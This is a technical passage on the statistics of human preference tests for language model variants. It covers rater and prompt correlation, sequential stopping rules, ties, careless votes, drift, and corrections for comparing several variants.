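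The savings would probably not carry over to a comparison of A and B. Preference votes are binary, with a win rate near 50%, where an interval narrows most slowly. For independent votes, a 97% interval 5 points wide requires about 1,880 judgments, compared with 1,051 in the fixed-size test. A team that only needs to know which variant is better would be collecting the extra judgments for precision it doesn't need.

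Pilditch justifies the approach partly by the stopping rule principle, saying that Bayesian inferences are valid whatever rule ended data collection. The principle guarantees only that the posterior is the same with or without early stopping, not that the interval contains the true score as often as it should. In one of Pilditch's simulations, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the shortfall to the limited sample size and says that optstop guarantees the width of the interval but not how often it contains the true value.

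The principle also requires a prior that doesn't change with the data. For individual right-or-wrong items, optstop uses what Pilditch calls a data-dependent prior, so the principle doesn't directly apply. Simulations are a better justification. Before using such a stopping rule on human votes, a team could simulate it with realistic raters and prompts and count how often the final interval contains the true win rate.

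## Correlated judgments from the same raters and prompts

Every stopping rule described so far assumes that judgments are independent, meaning that knowing one vote doesn't help predict the next. But to collect 1,051 judgments, a team usually hires far fewer people, perhaps 20, and each of them judges many prompts.

Raters have consistent tastes. Someone who dislikes long answers will keep voting against B if B writes at length. A prompt can also favour one variant regardless of who judges it. If B gets the date of a treaty wrong, five raters who see that answer will probably all vote for A, but the team has learned about only one mistake. Votes that share a cause in this way carry less information than the same number of independent votes.

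### Lasting differences between raters

Differences among raters cause problems here when they persist from one prompt to the next. Random disagreement from vote to vote does not, because the fixed-size formula already accounts for it. Simple agreement rates don't distinguish the two. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for language models, any two of the three human raters gave exactly the same score only 46% to 53% of the time, which could reflect random disagreement, persistent differences or both.

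In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German translation systems. Two raters' rankings of the systems had an average rank correlation of 0.40 on a single document and only 0.69 over all the documents both had rated. Averaging over many documents cancels most of the momentary noise, so much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from lasting differences between raters, such as how harshly they treat small errors. For English–Chinese, the correlation rose from 0.29 to 0.85, which suggests that the lasting differences between those raters were smaller.

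Taste probably matters more when the answers are close in quality. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that annotators agreed more when they compared very different systems, but not when they compared only the best ones. Comparing two variants of one model is more like comparing only the best systems.

### The design effect

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two judgments from the same cluster. For now, a cluster is all the judgments from one rater. If the variants are equally good overall, two judgments by the same rater favour the same variant with probability (1 + ρ)/2. With ρ = 0.02, that probability is 51%, compared with 50% if the judgments were uncorrelated.

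A correlation of ρ = 0.02 is small, but it corresponds to a noticeable difference in tastes. Each rater chooses B at a personal rate, and ρ is the variance of these rates divided by the variance of a single vote (about 0.25). The rates therefore have a standard deviation of about 7 points, so roughly a third of raters would choose B less than 43% or more than 57% of the time.

If each rater gives m judgments, correlation multiplies the variance of B's overall share by the design effect:

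design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The 1 is the variance that independent judgments would have. Each judgment also shares a rater with m − 1 others, and each of these adds ρ.

Suppose 20 raters give 50 judgments each and ρ is 0.02. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so the 1,000 judgments carry as much information as 1,000/1.98, or about 505, independent ones. The standard error is 2.2 percentage points, but the usual formula gives 1.6. A team that declares a winner at 1.96 calculated standard errors is using a threshold of 1.96/√1.98 = 1.39 true standard errors. Equal variants pass that threshold about 16% of the time, even if the team looks only once.

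Uneven workloads make the problem worse. If five of the 20 raters supply half of the judgments, the design effect rises to about 2.3 and the effective number of judgments falls to about 430. Riley and colleagues recommend giving every rater an equal share, even though the evaluation takes longer because fast raters have to stop when they reach their limit.

We chose ρ = 0.02 for illustration, and a team should estimate its own value from the spread of its raters' personal shares. With 50 judgments each, chance alone gives these shares a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and a ρ of 0.02 raises it to about 10. But 20 raters give only a rough estimate. An estimated design effect of 1.98 would have a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 4.2.

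### Why sequential boundaries don't help

Group sequential boundaries correct for the number of looks, but they assume that the z-score at each look has a standard deviation of one. Suppose the variants are equally good and the team uses Pocock's boundary of 2.41 with a look after every 200 judgments. If the same 20 raters each make ten judgments in every batch, the false positive rate is about 13% instead of 5%. This is lower than the single test's 16% only because Pocock's boundary is stricter at each look. If four new raters judge each batch, the rate is about 23%, because the early looks then depend on the tastes of very few people.

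An e-process does worse if the team keeps the same raters and sets no maximum number of judgments. Even if people in general are evenly split, the average preference of 20 particular raters will typically be 1 or 2 points away from 50%. An e-process with an adaptive stake will eventually detect that difference, so a team that keeps collecting judgments for as long as it takes is certain to declare a winner.

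Extra judgments from the same raters soon stop helping, because they measure those raters' tastes more precisely without showing how other people's tastes differ.

| Judgments per rater (20 raters, ρ = 0.02) | Total judgments | Equivalent independent judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 169 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 505 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 671 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 803 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 911 |

The last column can't exceed the number of raters divided by ρ, which is 1,000 here, so these 20 raters can't supply the 1,051 independent judgments in the running example, however many judgments they make.

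### Lee's analysis of correlation

Lee checked whether correlated votes could explain why small differences between models in Chatbot Arena are hard to detect. For each well-sampled pair of models, Lee compared the ordinary standard error with a cluster-robust one, which allows any correlation among votes on the same prompt. The median ratio of the two errors was 1.000, and the 99th percentile was below 1.001. Lee concludes that small margins, not correlated votes, make the differences hard to detect.

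This result was almost inevitable because over 99.9% of the prompts had only one judgment for a given pair of models, and when m is 1, the design effect is 1 whatever the correlation. The check also doesn't test whether votes by the same person are correlated. Arena users averaged fewer than three votes each, spread over many pairs of models, so their tastes probably caused little correlation, but a team with 20 paid raters can't assume the same.

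Lee also calculated how many judgments a test needs at different correlations. For a 5-point margin, a ρ of 0.0001 raises the number from 1,051 to 1,174, and a ρ of 0.001 raises it above 10,000. Correlation matters much less for easy comparisons. The median Arena pair needs 26 judgments without correlation and 34 with a ρ of 0.01.

The formula gives such large numbers for close pairs because it treats all the judgments as one cluster, as if a single rater had given them all. At ρ = 0.001, that rater could never provide more information than 1,000 independent judgments, so no number of judgments from that rater could match 1,051 independent ones. Lee calls the assumption conservative. It is far too pessimistic for a test with many raters, as the next table shows for the same 5-point margin.

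| ρ | All judgments in one cluster (Lee) | Raters with 50 judgments each | Raters with 10 judgments each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,051 | 1,051 | 1,051 |
| 0.0001 | 1,174 | 1,056 | 1,052 |
| 0.001 | over 10,000 | 1,102 | 1,060 |
| 0.01 | over 10,000 | 1,566 | 1,146 |

Measuring the effect of raters requires data that identify them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) used three such datasets to simulate comparisons between a model that matched human ratings and a slightly worse one, resampling the ratings in different ways. In one dataset, 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation ignored who had given each rating, and 0.045 when it kept each person's ratings together.

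Another dataset contains social media comments that raters judged for toxicity in batches of 20. When the simulation accounted for the batches, the smallest number of ratings that gave a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The simulation tried only a few numbers of ratings, so the true ratio could be well below or above five. For some other measures, the number only doubled. Raters judged single texts here rather than choosing between two answers, but the problem has the same cause.

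### More prompts or more raters per prompt

A team with a fixed budget can spread its judgments over many prompts or ask several people about each of fewer prompts. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare this choice to judging a restaurant, where a thousand people can each try one meal or 20 people can all try the same 50 meals.

The better choice for a preference test depends on how much of the variation comes from raters and how much from prompts. If the workload is balanced, the variance of B's share, relative to that of a single vote, is

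ρ_rater/R + ρ_prompt/Q + (1 − ρ_rater − ρ_prompt)/n

where R is the number of raters, Q the number of prompts and n the number of judgments. Each ρ is the correlation between two votes that share only a rater or only a prompt. The next table uses 0.02 for raters and 0.10 for prompts.

| How the team collects 1,000 judgments | Equivalent independent judgments |
|---|---|
| 1,000 raters, one prompt each, all different | 1,000 |
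| 100 raters, 10 prompts each, all different | 847 |
| 20 raters, 50 prompts each, all different | 505 |
| 20 raters, all on the same 50 prompts | 258 |
| 100 raters, all on the same 10 prompts | 90 |

The value for prompts is again only an illustration, but the variance between prompts can be large. On MT-Bench, where several people judged each prompt, Lee's median estimate of this variance was 0.066, compared with 0.015 for the noise from having few judgments per prompt.

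Research appears to conflict on whether to spend a rating budget on more items or more raters per item. Riley and colleagues recommend one rater per item in translation, so that the budget covers as many items as possible. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that 1,000 ratings or fewer could reliably separate two models on at least one measure in every dataset tested, but almost always with more than ten raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make results more reproducible for the same total budget.

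Most of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Some of the measures in *Forest vs Tree* compare a model's outputs with the full range of human opinion on each item, and capturing that range takes many raters. Korn and Welty report that more items are generally better when the goal is to match the majority vote. A win rate is an average over prompts, so a team doesn't need to know how opinion divides on any one of them. *Forest vs Tree* also simulated responses as independent across items, which leaves out preferences that a rater carries from one item to the next.

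The best plan for a preference test is therefore to use many raters, with few judgments from each and one judgment per prompt. At ρ = 0.02, matching 1,051 independent judgments takes about 1,240 judgments if 124 raters give 10 each, or about 2,080 if each rater gives 50. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a large comparison of speech systems in Indian languages, found that rankings became stable with 100 to 200 raters. Once there were 200 raters, adding sentences mainly made the scores more precise and did little to stabilise the ranking.

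Recruiting and training raters also costs money. If each new rater costs as much as c judgments, the cheapest workload is about √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ) judgments per rater, or 22 when c = 10 and ρ = 0.02. With only one judgment per prompt, the team can't see whether its raters agree, but it can check by giving a small set of prompts to several raters.

### Correcting the analysis

If a team already has 1,000 judgments from 20 raters, it can at least calculate the right standard error without knowing ρ, by using a cluster-robust standard error. This method adds up each rater's deviations from the overall share before squaring them, so when a rater's votes lean the same way, they raise the standard error more than independent votes would.

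When all raters give the same number of judgments, this amounts to treating each rater's personal share as one observation. Lindon (2026) proves a general version of this result in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes*. With 20 raters, the team applies an ordinary t-test to the 20 shares, and the threshold is 2.09 standard errors instead of 1.96. The correction restores the false positive rate but can't recover the information lost to correlation. If B's true win rate is 55%, the test has about 57% power, whereas a calculation that assumed independence would have given 88%.

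Clustering by rater isn't enough if several raters judge the same prompts, because votes from different raters are then correlated too. A model with crossed random effects accounts for both sources of correlation by giving each rater and each prompt its own adjustment to the odds that B wins. Teams can use the same approach when planning a test to choose the numbers of prompts and raters together. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a course chapter on AI evaluation, calls this a D-study. With only a few raters or prompts, however, estimates of how much they vary are unreliable.

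All of these methods require a consistent identifier for each rater. Pandita and colleagues say that public benchmarks often omit it. A team that buys judgments should ask for anonymous rater identifiers before collection begins.

### Sequential tests with raters as the unit

A group sequential test can use the corrected standard error at each look, but the team must change how it measures the information fraction. *Combining Covariate Adjustment with Group Sequential, Information Adaptive Designs* (2022) defines information as one divided by the variance of the estimate. Information is proportional to the number of judgments if they are independent, but if they are correlated it depends on which raters gave them.

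| Judgments so far, out of 1,000 | Information if the same 20 raters share every batch | Information if four new raters supply each batch |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 34% | 20% |
| 400 | 57% | 40% |
| 600 | 75% | 60% |
| 800 | 89% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

When the same raters are used throughout, early judgments add more information than later ones. After 500 of 1,000 judgments, the information fraction is 67% rather than 50%. If this is the only interim look, the O'Brien–Fleming spending function gives a boundary of 2.50 for the corrected z-score, compared with 2.96 at an information fraction of 50%.

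The team can also set its maximum in terms of information rather than number of judgments, as *Group sequential methods for interim monitoring of randomized clinical trials* (2022) describes. To detect a 5-point margin with 90% power in a single test, it needs a standard error of about 1.54 points. With the same 20 raters, the standard error could never fall below 1.58 points, so the team would learn during collection that it needs more raters.

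Standard boundaries also require each batch's evidence to be independent of earlier batches. This holds if each batch has new raters, or if the same raters contribute equally to every batch. It can fail if a few fast raters dominate the early batches. In *Robust Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Generalized Estimating Equations*, Provost and Wahed (2026) use the data to estimate how the test statistics at different looks are correlated, then calculate the boundaries from that estimate. Unlike earlier methods, theirs doesn't need a correct model of the correlation within each cluster. It still relies on large-sample approximations, so a handful of raters isn't enough.

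An e-process can also update once per rater instead of once per vote. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* treats each survey respondent as one unit, even though each makes several choices. Its method often reduced the average sample size by more than 25% compared with a fixed-size design. Lindon's e-process likewise updates only after a cluster is complete. It allows any pattern of correlation within clusters, but its error guarantee is approximate and improves as the number of clusters grows.

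For preference votes, a simpler version has an exact guarantee. If a rater favours B in a share X of the judgments, the gambler's capital is multiplied by

1 + λ(2X − 1)

where λ is the stake, from 0 to 1. A rater who favours B in 30 of 50 judgments has an X of 0.6 and multiplies the capital by 1 + 0.2λ. If the average person prefers neither variant, and the team draws raters at random and gives them different prompts, each bet is fair no matter how correlated one rater's votes are.

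Short workloads again require far fewer judgments in total. With B's true win rate at 55%, ρ at 0.02 and the best allowed stake, the capital reaches 40 after about 92 raters if each gives 10 judgments, or 920 judgments. With 50 judgments per rater, it takes about 47 raters, or 2,350 judgments.

The team must fix each rater's workload in advance and wait until the rater has finished before analysing their judgments. Spotify's *The Peeking Problem 2.0 (Part 1)* explains that sequential tests usually assume a unit's data are complete when it enters the analysis, and that false positive rates can rise substantially if more measurements of the same unit arrive later. But if all 20 raters work in parallel and finish on Friday, the team has nothing to analyse before then and can't stop early. It can avoid this by hiring raters in waves.

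If a supplier won't identify its raters, the team can treat each batch as a single observation, provided that each batch has its own raters and prompts. Ten batches of 100 judgments then give only ten observations, so the test will have less power to detect a small margin than a test that uses rater identities.

### These raters or people in general

All of these corrections assume that the team wants to know what people outside the test would prefer, which isn't always so. Suppose a legal publisher is choosing a model for its 20 editors, and all 20 act as raters. Their tastes are exactly what the publisher wants to measure. If each editor judges 50 different prompts, the ordinary test keeps its 5% error rate, because the null hypothesis is that these 20 people, on average, prefer neither variant. The "false" winners in the earlier 16% mostly reflect real preferences of a particular group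 of raters, and they are errors only when the team applies them to everyone else.

Prompts can also be treated as either a fixed set or a sample. If a customer will run the model only on 50 fixed forms, differences between those forms aren't a source of error, and it makes sense to have several raters judge each one. For a general-purpose assistant, the 50 prompts are a sample of everything users might ask, so the team needs more of them.

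Most developers want to know about users in general, so they should count variation among raters as error. But a cluster-robust standard error reflects only variation among the kind of people the team could have hired. If all 124 raters are university graduates from one agency, the standard error estimates how much the result might change with other graduates from that agency, not whether teenagers or retired people would make the same choice.

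## Ties, careless answers and change over time

The running example has so far counted only judgments that favour A or B, but raters often call a tie. In the well-sampled Chatbot Arena pairs that Lee studied, the median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% among pairs with margins of 10 points or less. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used three other sets of Arena votes, in which roughly 30% to 40% were draws. A team comparing two close variants should expect many ties and decide how to treat them before it sees any votes.

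### Discarding, splitting or modelling ties

Suppose 30% of judgments are ties and B wins 55% of the rest. If the team discards the ties, it still needs 1,051 decisive judgments, so it must collect about 1,500 in total.

The team could instead count each tie as half a vote for each variant. B's average score is then 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 50% = 53.5%. This shrinks the margin from 5 points to 3.5, which makes the difference harder to detect, but it also reduces the noise, because a tie always scores one half. The variance of a single judgment falls from 0.25 to 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175. The two effects cancel, so the team again needs about 1,500 judgments, as long as it uses the smaller variance.

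| Treatment of ties | B's expected score | Judgments to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | 55% | 1,501 |
| Half a vote each, variance 0.175 | 53.5% | 1,501 |
| Half a vote each, variance 0.25 | 53.5% | 2,145 |
| Coin toss for each tie | 53.5% | 2,145 |

Lee calls discarding ties the best case, because splitting them raised the required number of judgments by about 60% for a pair at the 10th percentile of margins. Much of that increase is an artefact, because the calculation gives split ties the usual variance and compares a count of decisive judgments with a count of all judgments. Lee also tried counting every tie against one of the models, which can create a winner by itself. If two equal models, A and B, tie 30% of the time and every tie counts against B, A wins 65% of the votes.

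A statistical model can also treat a tie as a separate outcome. TrueSkill, a rating system designed to match players on Xbox Live, predicts a draw when two performances differ by less than a set amount. In such a model, a tie is evidence that the two sides are close in quality.

Tang and colleagues doubt that a tie between two language models means they are equally good. They went through the votes in order, using four rating systems to predict each outcome before updating the ratings. Skipping the updates for ties improved accuracy by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, usually about one percentage point or less, even though the systems still had to predict ties. Skipping the same number of updates at random made no difference. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, while the closeness of the two models' ratings hardly affected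 the chance of a tie. Lee, in contrast, found that closely matched models tied much more often. Lee's data included many very unequal pairs, which may explain the disagreement.

The team in the running example doesn't need to settle this. If its statistical model allows any tie rate, ties carry no information about which variant is better, so the test gives the same result whether the team keeps or discards them. Ties are a bigger problem for rankings of many models. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) reports that the Bradley–Terry model, a common ranking method, performed poorly when a large share of comparisons were ties.

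The information fraction already excludes ties, and in a betting-based test a tie leaves the gambler's capital unchanged. A team running a sequential test should therefore base its stopping boundaries on the number of decisive judgments and its budget on all judgments collected, including ties.

### What a win rate means when ties are common

If raters comparing models A and B judge 60% of comparisons to be ties and prefer B in 55% of the rest, they prefer B in 22% of all comparisons and A in 18%. B's net preference, the difference between these shares, is 4 points. Without ties, the same win rate would mean a net preference of 10 points. Reporting a win rate without the tie rate can therefore make an improvement that raters rarely notice look substantial.

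Discarding ties can't reverse the winner, because B's win rate is above 50% exactly when its net preference is positive. But it gives more weight to prompts that produce few ties. If Tang and colleagues are right, the result depends less on easy questions, which may be a large part of normal use.

The treatment of ties matters most in an equivalence test. If the variants are equally good and raters tie 60% of the time, a team needs about 16,900 judgments for a 90% chance of showing that the win rate among decisive judgments is within 2 points of 50%. It needs only about 2,700 for the same chance of showing that B's score, with ties counted as half a win, is within 2 points of 50%. The second result limits the net preference to 4 points, which may be all the team needs to know.

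Some evaluations remove the tie option. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, made raters choose a side unless neither response was valid, to discourage neutral answers and make raters look more closely. In the running example, forcing a choice helps only if raters who would have called a tie have some real preference. If those raters guess, the team needs 2,145 judgments instead of 1,501. The team breaks even if they favour B about 52.3% of the time.

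Wang and colleagues found that raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same helpfulness score. This is weak evidence of hidden preferences, because the analysis kept only the three most similar of up to five answers, and at least three of five people will always agree even if they are guessing between two options.

A forced choice can also hide that both answers are bad. In the multilingual evaluation *PARIKSHA* (2024), people picked a winner in 53% of the comparisons where they had marked both answers as containing made-up content. Chatbot Arena lets voters record this with a separate "both are bad" button.

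### Random answers and position bias

Some raters click without reading. If a share r of judgments is random, those votes split evenly on average, so the margin shrinks from δ to (1 − r)δ and the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r)².

| Random answers | B's expected win rate | Judgments for 90% power | Power with 1,051 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 1,051 | 90% |
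| 10% | 54.5% | 1,298 | 83% |
| 30% | 53.5% | 2,145 | 62% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 4,203 | 37% |

If the variants are equal, random answers leave the win rate at 50% and the false positive rate at 5%. But the team finds fewer real improvements, so false winners make up a larger share of the winners it declares. Random answers also slow down an e-process. With 30% random answers and a 10% stake, the average number of judgments B needs to win rises from 737 to about 1,850. A 7% stake, which suits the smaller margin, reduces this to about 1,500.

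Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced some of 55,000 Arena votes with random ones. With 10% random votes, one of the three models they followed rose five places on the leaderboard, another fell five, and the third kept its place. Movement in both directions suggests that closely spaced ranks shift easily by chance, rather than that random votes favour particular models.

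Randomising which side each variant appears on turns position bias into random answers, which reduce statistical power in the same way. This works only if the team randomises every comparison separately. If it chose the sides once per rater, a rater who always clicks the right-hand answer would vote for the same variant every time.

People's position bias seems to be small. In the data for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, and raters also more often gave the second response the higher helpfulness score. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which randomised positions, people chose the second response almost exactly 50% of the time, while the AI judge Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it over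 60%.

If 5% of votes go to the second answer regardless of quality, the team needs about 1,165 judgments instead of 1,051, even if it randomises the order of the answers. If B always came second, the test would find a significant winner about 37% of the time when the variants were equal.

Careless answers do more harm when they follow a rule that favours one variant. Suppose A and B are equally good, but B writes longer answers, and in 10% of comparisons voters pick the longer answer without reading either. B then wins 0.9 × 50% + 10% = 55% of the votes, which is the advantage the team is looking for. Randomising which side each answer appears on doesn't help, because B's answers are longer on either side.

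Careless raters are hard to identify. Zhao and colleagues gave four motivated students clear guidelines and unlimited time to rate answers to subjective questions, and the students agreed very little with one another. Disagreement with other raters is therefore poor evidence of carelessness, and removing people for it can create false winners. Suppose 20 raters each cast 50 votes at random, and the team drops the four who voted most often against the leading variant. An ordinary test on the remaining 800 votes will show a winner about half the time.

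Checks that don't depend on which variant a rater favours are safer. The team can include pairs with one plainly broken answer, or show some pairs again with the sides swapped. *PARIKSHA* repeated 10% of its comparisons this way, and people's choices were over 90% consistent on average. Random choices between two answers would match only half the time, so over 90% consistency implies that at most about a fifth of the choices were random.

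### When the win rate changes during the test

If the win rate changes during a test, which is called drift, the test can pick a winner that later votes would not support. The quickest raters, the easiest prompts or one week's users may dominate the first judgments. *An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) lists user groups, times of day and days of the week as likely sources of change in online experiments. Chiang and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena's votes spike when the site adds models or updates its leaderboard. These events may also change who votes.

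Suppose B wins 58% of the first 300 judgments and 50% of all later ones, perhaps because the early raters were programmers who liked its code. The chance that B wins the test then depends on the stopping rule.

| Test | Chance that B wins |
|---|---|
| Fixed-size, 1,051 judgments | 31% |
| O'Brien–Fleming, five looks | about 39% |
| Pocock, five looks | about 63% |
| E-process with a 10% stake, no maximum | about 63% |

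With Pocock's boundary, B wins at the first look, after 254 votes, more than half the time. In the fixed-size test, 751 later votes dilute B's early advantage. The team can also compare early and late votes, which it couldn't do if it stopped at 254. That comparison has about a 65% chance of detecting the change at the 5% level.

Lee compared the first and last 50 votes for each well-sampled Arena pair and found no systematic drift toward closer results. This is reassuring about Arena as a whole, but it is weak evidence about any one pair, because the difference between two win rates from 50 votes each has a standard error of about 10 points. The comparison would usually miss an 8-point change in a single pair.

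### Three different null hypotheses

Whether B's wins in this example are errors depends on the hypothesis being tested. In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) distinguish two null hypotheses. The strong one is that one forecaster is no better than another at any time, and the weak one is that it has been no better on average so far. A team running a preference test also has to consider its target population, meaning the people and prompts it cares about.

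| Null hypothesis | When B wins 58%, then 50% |
|---|---|
| Raters do not prefer B at any time | False, because the early raters preferred B |
| Raters have not preferred B on average so far | False, because B's average is 58% after 300 judgments and 52.3% after 1,051 |
| The target population does not prefer B on average | True if the later raters represent it |

A win for B in a group sequential test, or in an e-process with a constant stake on B, is evidence against the first two hypotheses. Both tests depend on B's total lead, so its losses on bad days offset its wins on good days. A win in an e-process whose stake changes may be evidence against only the first hypothesis. *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (2021) shows that adaptive bets can lose their error guarantee when the null hypothesis concerns an average, while certain fixed mixtures of bets keep it.

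Choe and Ramdas illustrate the problem with a forecaster who is slightly better every Sunday and much worse on other days. Suppose B wins 60% of comparisons on Sundays and 45% on other days. A gambler who bets only on Sundays, and stakes 20% of their capital on B each time, reaches a capital of 40 after about 180 votes. This correctly shows that raters sometimes prefer B, but B's average win rate is only 47%, so a team that released B because of this result would be choosing the worse variant.

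Some confidence sequences allow for change by estimating the average so far, as in *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021). *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) makes inferences about the observed sample and relies on random assignment, so its results hold even if behaviour changes. Lindon and Kallus extend this approach to outcomes that arrive late, such as revenue, in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026). These methods describe the people already in the experiment, so they can't be used to reject the hypothesis about the target population unless those people and their prompts represent that population.

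### Making early judgments representative

The most useful precaution is to shuffle the whole list of prompts and assign them to raters at random. Suppose the 58% win rate came from 300 easy prompts out of 1,051. After shuffling, B's expected win rate is 52.3% throughout, and its chance of winning at the first look under Pocock's rule falls from more than half to about 4%. A win is then evidence that raters prefer the winner on average across the whole list.

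Quick raters can dominate the early votes even when the prompts are shuffled. The team can limit how many judgments each rater gives per batch and wait for the slower raters before checking the results. It can also balance each batch across strata, which are groups of similar prompts or raters. If coding makes up 40% of normal use, a batch of 200 judgments should contain 80 on coding prompts.

Reordering cannot add next week's users to this week's data. If behaviour varies by day, the team should collect data for at least one full week and check the results only after complete weeks. This reduces the savings from early stopping. Even a full week may be unusual, for example just after a product launch.

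The team should also keep the raters' instructions, both variants and their settings unchanged during the test. If the team has to rewrite confusing instructions, it is safest to start a new test, because combining the results from before and after the change would average the answers to two different questions.

### Pooled and stratified designs

To balance batches, a team must choose which mix of prompts to represent, and that choice can decide which model wins. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) used about 55,000 Arena comparisons to estimate how the ranking of five models changes with prompt length. Some models changed places as prompts grew longer, but the uncertainty also grew, and many differences were not statistically significant. The method fits a straight line relating each model's quality to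 prompt length. Lines with different slopes must cross somewhere, so a reversal at lengths with few prompts needs separate confirmation.

If the team has already collected the wrong mix, it can reweight the votes. Suppose coding is 20% of normal use but half of the judgments, and B wins 60% of coding comparisons and 48% of the others. B's unweighted win rate is 54%, but its win rate for normal use is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 48% = 50.4%. The team can estimate this by weighting each vote by its stratum's share of normal use divided by its share of the judgments. The weights are 0.4 for coding and 1.6 for everything else. Uneven weights reduce precision, so the team needs about 36% more judgments than if it had collected the right mix from the start.

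*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares two anytime-valid designs for such a weighted average. A pooled design draws prompts in the target proportions, or reweights them, and keeps one confidence sequence for the overall difference. A stratified design keeps a separate confidence sequence for each stratum and combines them. The stratified design lets the team report each stratum or change the weights later, but each interval needs a stricter error rate and uses fewer judgments. With J equally important and equally variable strata, the combined interval is at least √J times as wide as the pooled one, so four strata need at least four times as many judgments to reach the same width.

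Hait tested both designs by resampling two language models' answers to questions in 57 academic subjects. The stronger model was ahead by about 10 percentage points overall and led in every subject. The pooled design identified it after a median of 305 paired answers, while the best stratified versions needed about 24,000 to 30,000. The test used answers scored as right or wrong rather than human preferences. Hait also acknowledges that the stratified method is deliberately conservative. Less conservative methods can combine evidence across strata when the team needs only an overall result.

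A team that is unsure of its mix of users can list several plausible mixes in advance and declare B the winner only if B is better under all of them. This takes fewer answers than separate guarantees for every stratum. It needs no stricter threshold for each mix, because a false win would require B to pass the test for a mix where it is not better. In Hait's replay, testing one mix for a lead in a single direction took a median of 185 to 205 paired answers, and requiring a lead under three similar mixes took 285. Very different mixes would probably require more answers, and if B wins under some and loses under others, the team has to decide which users matter most.

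## Comparing several variants at once

The running example has one new variant, but teams often train several and want to know which is best. Suppose the team has its current variant, A, and five new ones, B to F. Six variants form 15 pairs, and in a side-by-side evaluation each pair needs its own judgments.

Testing every pair brings back the multiple testing problem. If all six variants are equally good and the team runs a fixed-size test on each pair, the chance of at least one false winner is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. If the team also peeks at each pair's results five times, the chance rises to 90%.

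The family-wise error rate is the probability of making at least one false claim in a set of comparisons. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this definition to leaderboards that people check repeatedly. The extended definition includes a false claim made at any check so far, even if it is later withdrawn.

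A published ranking needs this protection because readers may rely on any line of it. A team that only wants to release the best variant needs it less, since a false claim about the two worst variants won't change which one it releases.

### Correcting for 30 directions

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error rate equally among the tests. With 15 pairs, each test is allowed 0.33% instead of 5%. A winner's share must then be at least 2.94 standard errors above one half, and a fixed-size test needs 1,778 judgments per pair instead of 1,051.

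E-processes test each direction separately, so comparing every pair among six variants takes 30 tests. One tests whether B beats A, and another tests whether A beats B. With a single test and a 5% error rate, evaluators can declare a winner once the e-process reaches 20. Splitting the 5% equally among 30 tests raises the threshold for each to 600.

Raising the threshold 30-fold only roughly doubles the number of judgments needed, because capital grows exponentially when a variant really is better. At a true win rate of 55% and the ideal stake of 10%, the average rises from about 598 judgments to 1,277. The next table extends the calculation to more variants.

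| Variants | Directions | Threshold | Average judgments per pair at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 40 | 737 |
| 6 | 30 | 600 | 1,277 |
| 20 | 380 | 7,600 | 1,784 |
| 395 | 155,630 | 3,112,600 | 2,985 |

Adding variants increases the total number of judgments much more through the extra pairs than through the correction. Going from six variants to 20 increases the number of pairs from 15 to 190, while the correction adds 40% to the judgments needed for each pair.

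Gao and colleagues use a less strict correction called e-Holm. Its threshold is 20 plus the combined shortfall of all gamblers whose capital is below 20. If all the other gamblers have nothing, the threshold is again 600. But once the 15 gamblers who are right have each passed 20, only the 15 who are wrong still add to the threshold, and it falls to about 320. In the running example, this saves about 125 judgments per pair, or 10%.

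A poor choice of stake can delay results more than any correction does. Khosravi and Huo simulated six models whose accuracy ranged from 50% to 60% in steps of 2 points. After 20,000 questions, their method had settled 7 of the 15 pairs with a fixed stake of 25%, and 14 with a mixture of five stakes.

### Four goals and their costs

A team with six variants may want to find the best one, find the top few, rank all six, or check which new variants beat the current one. These goals require different comparisons.

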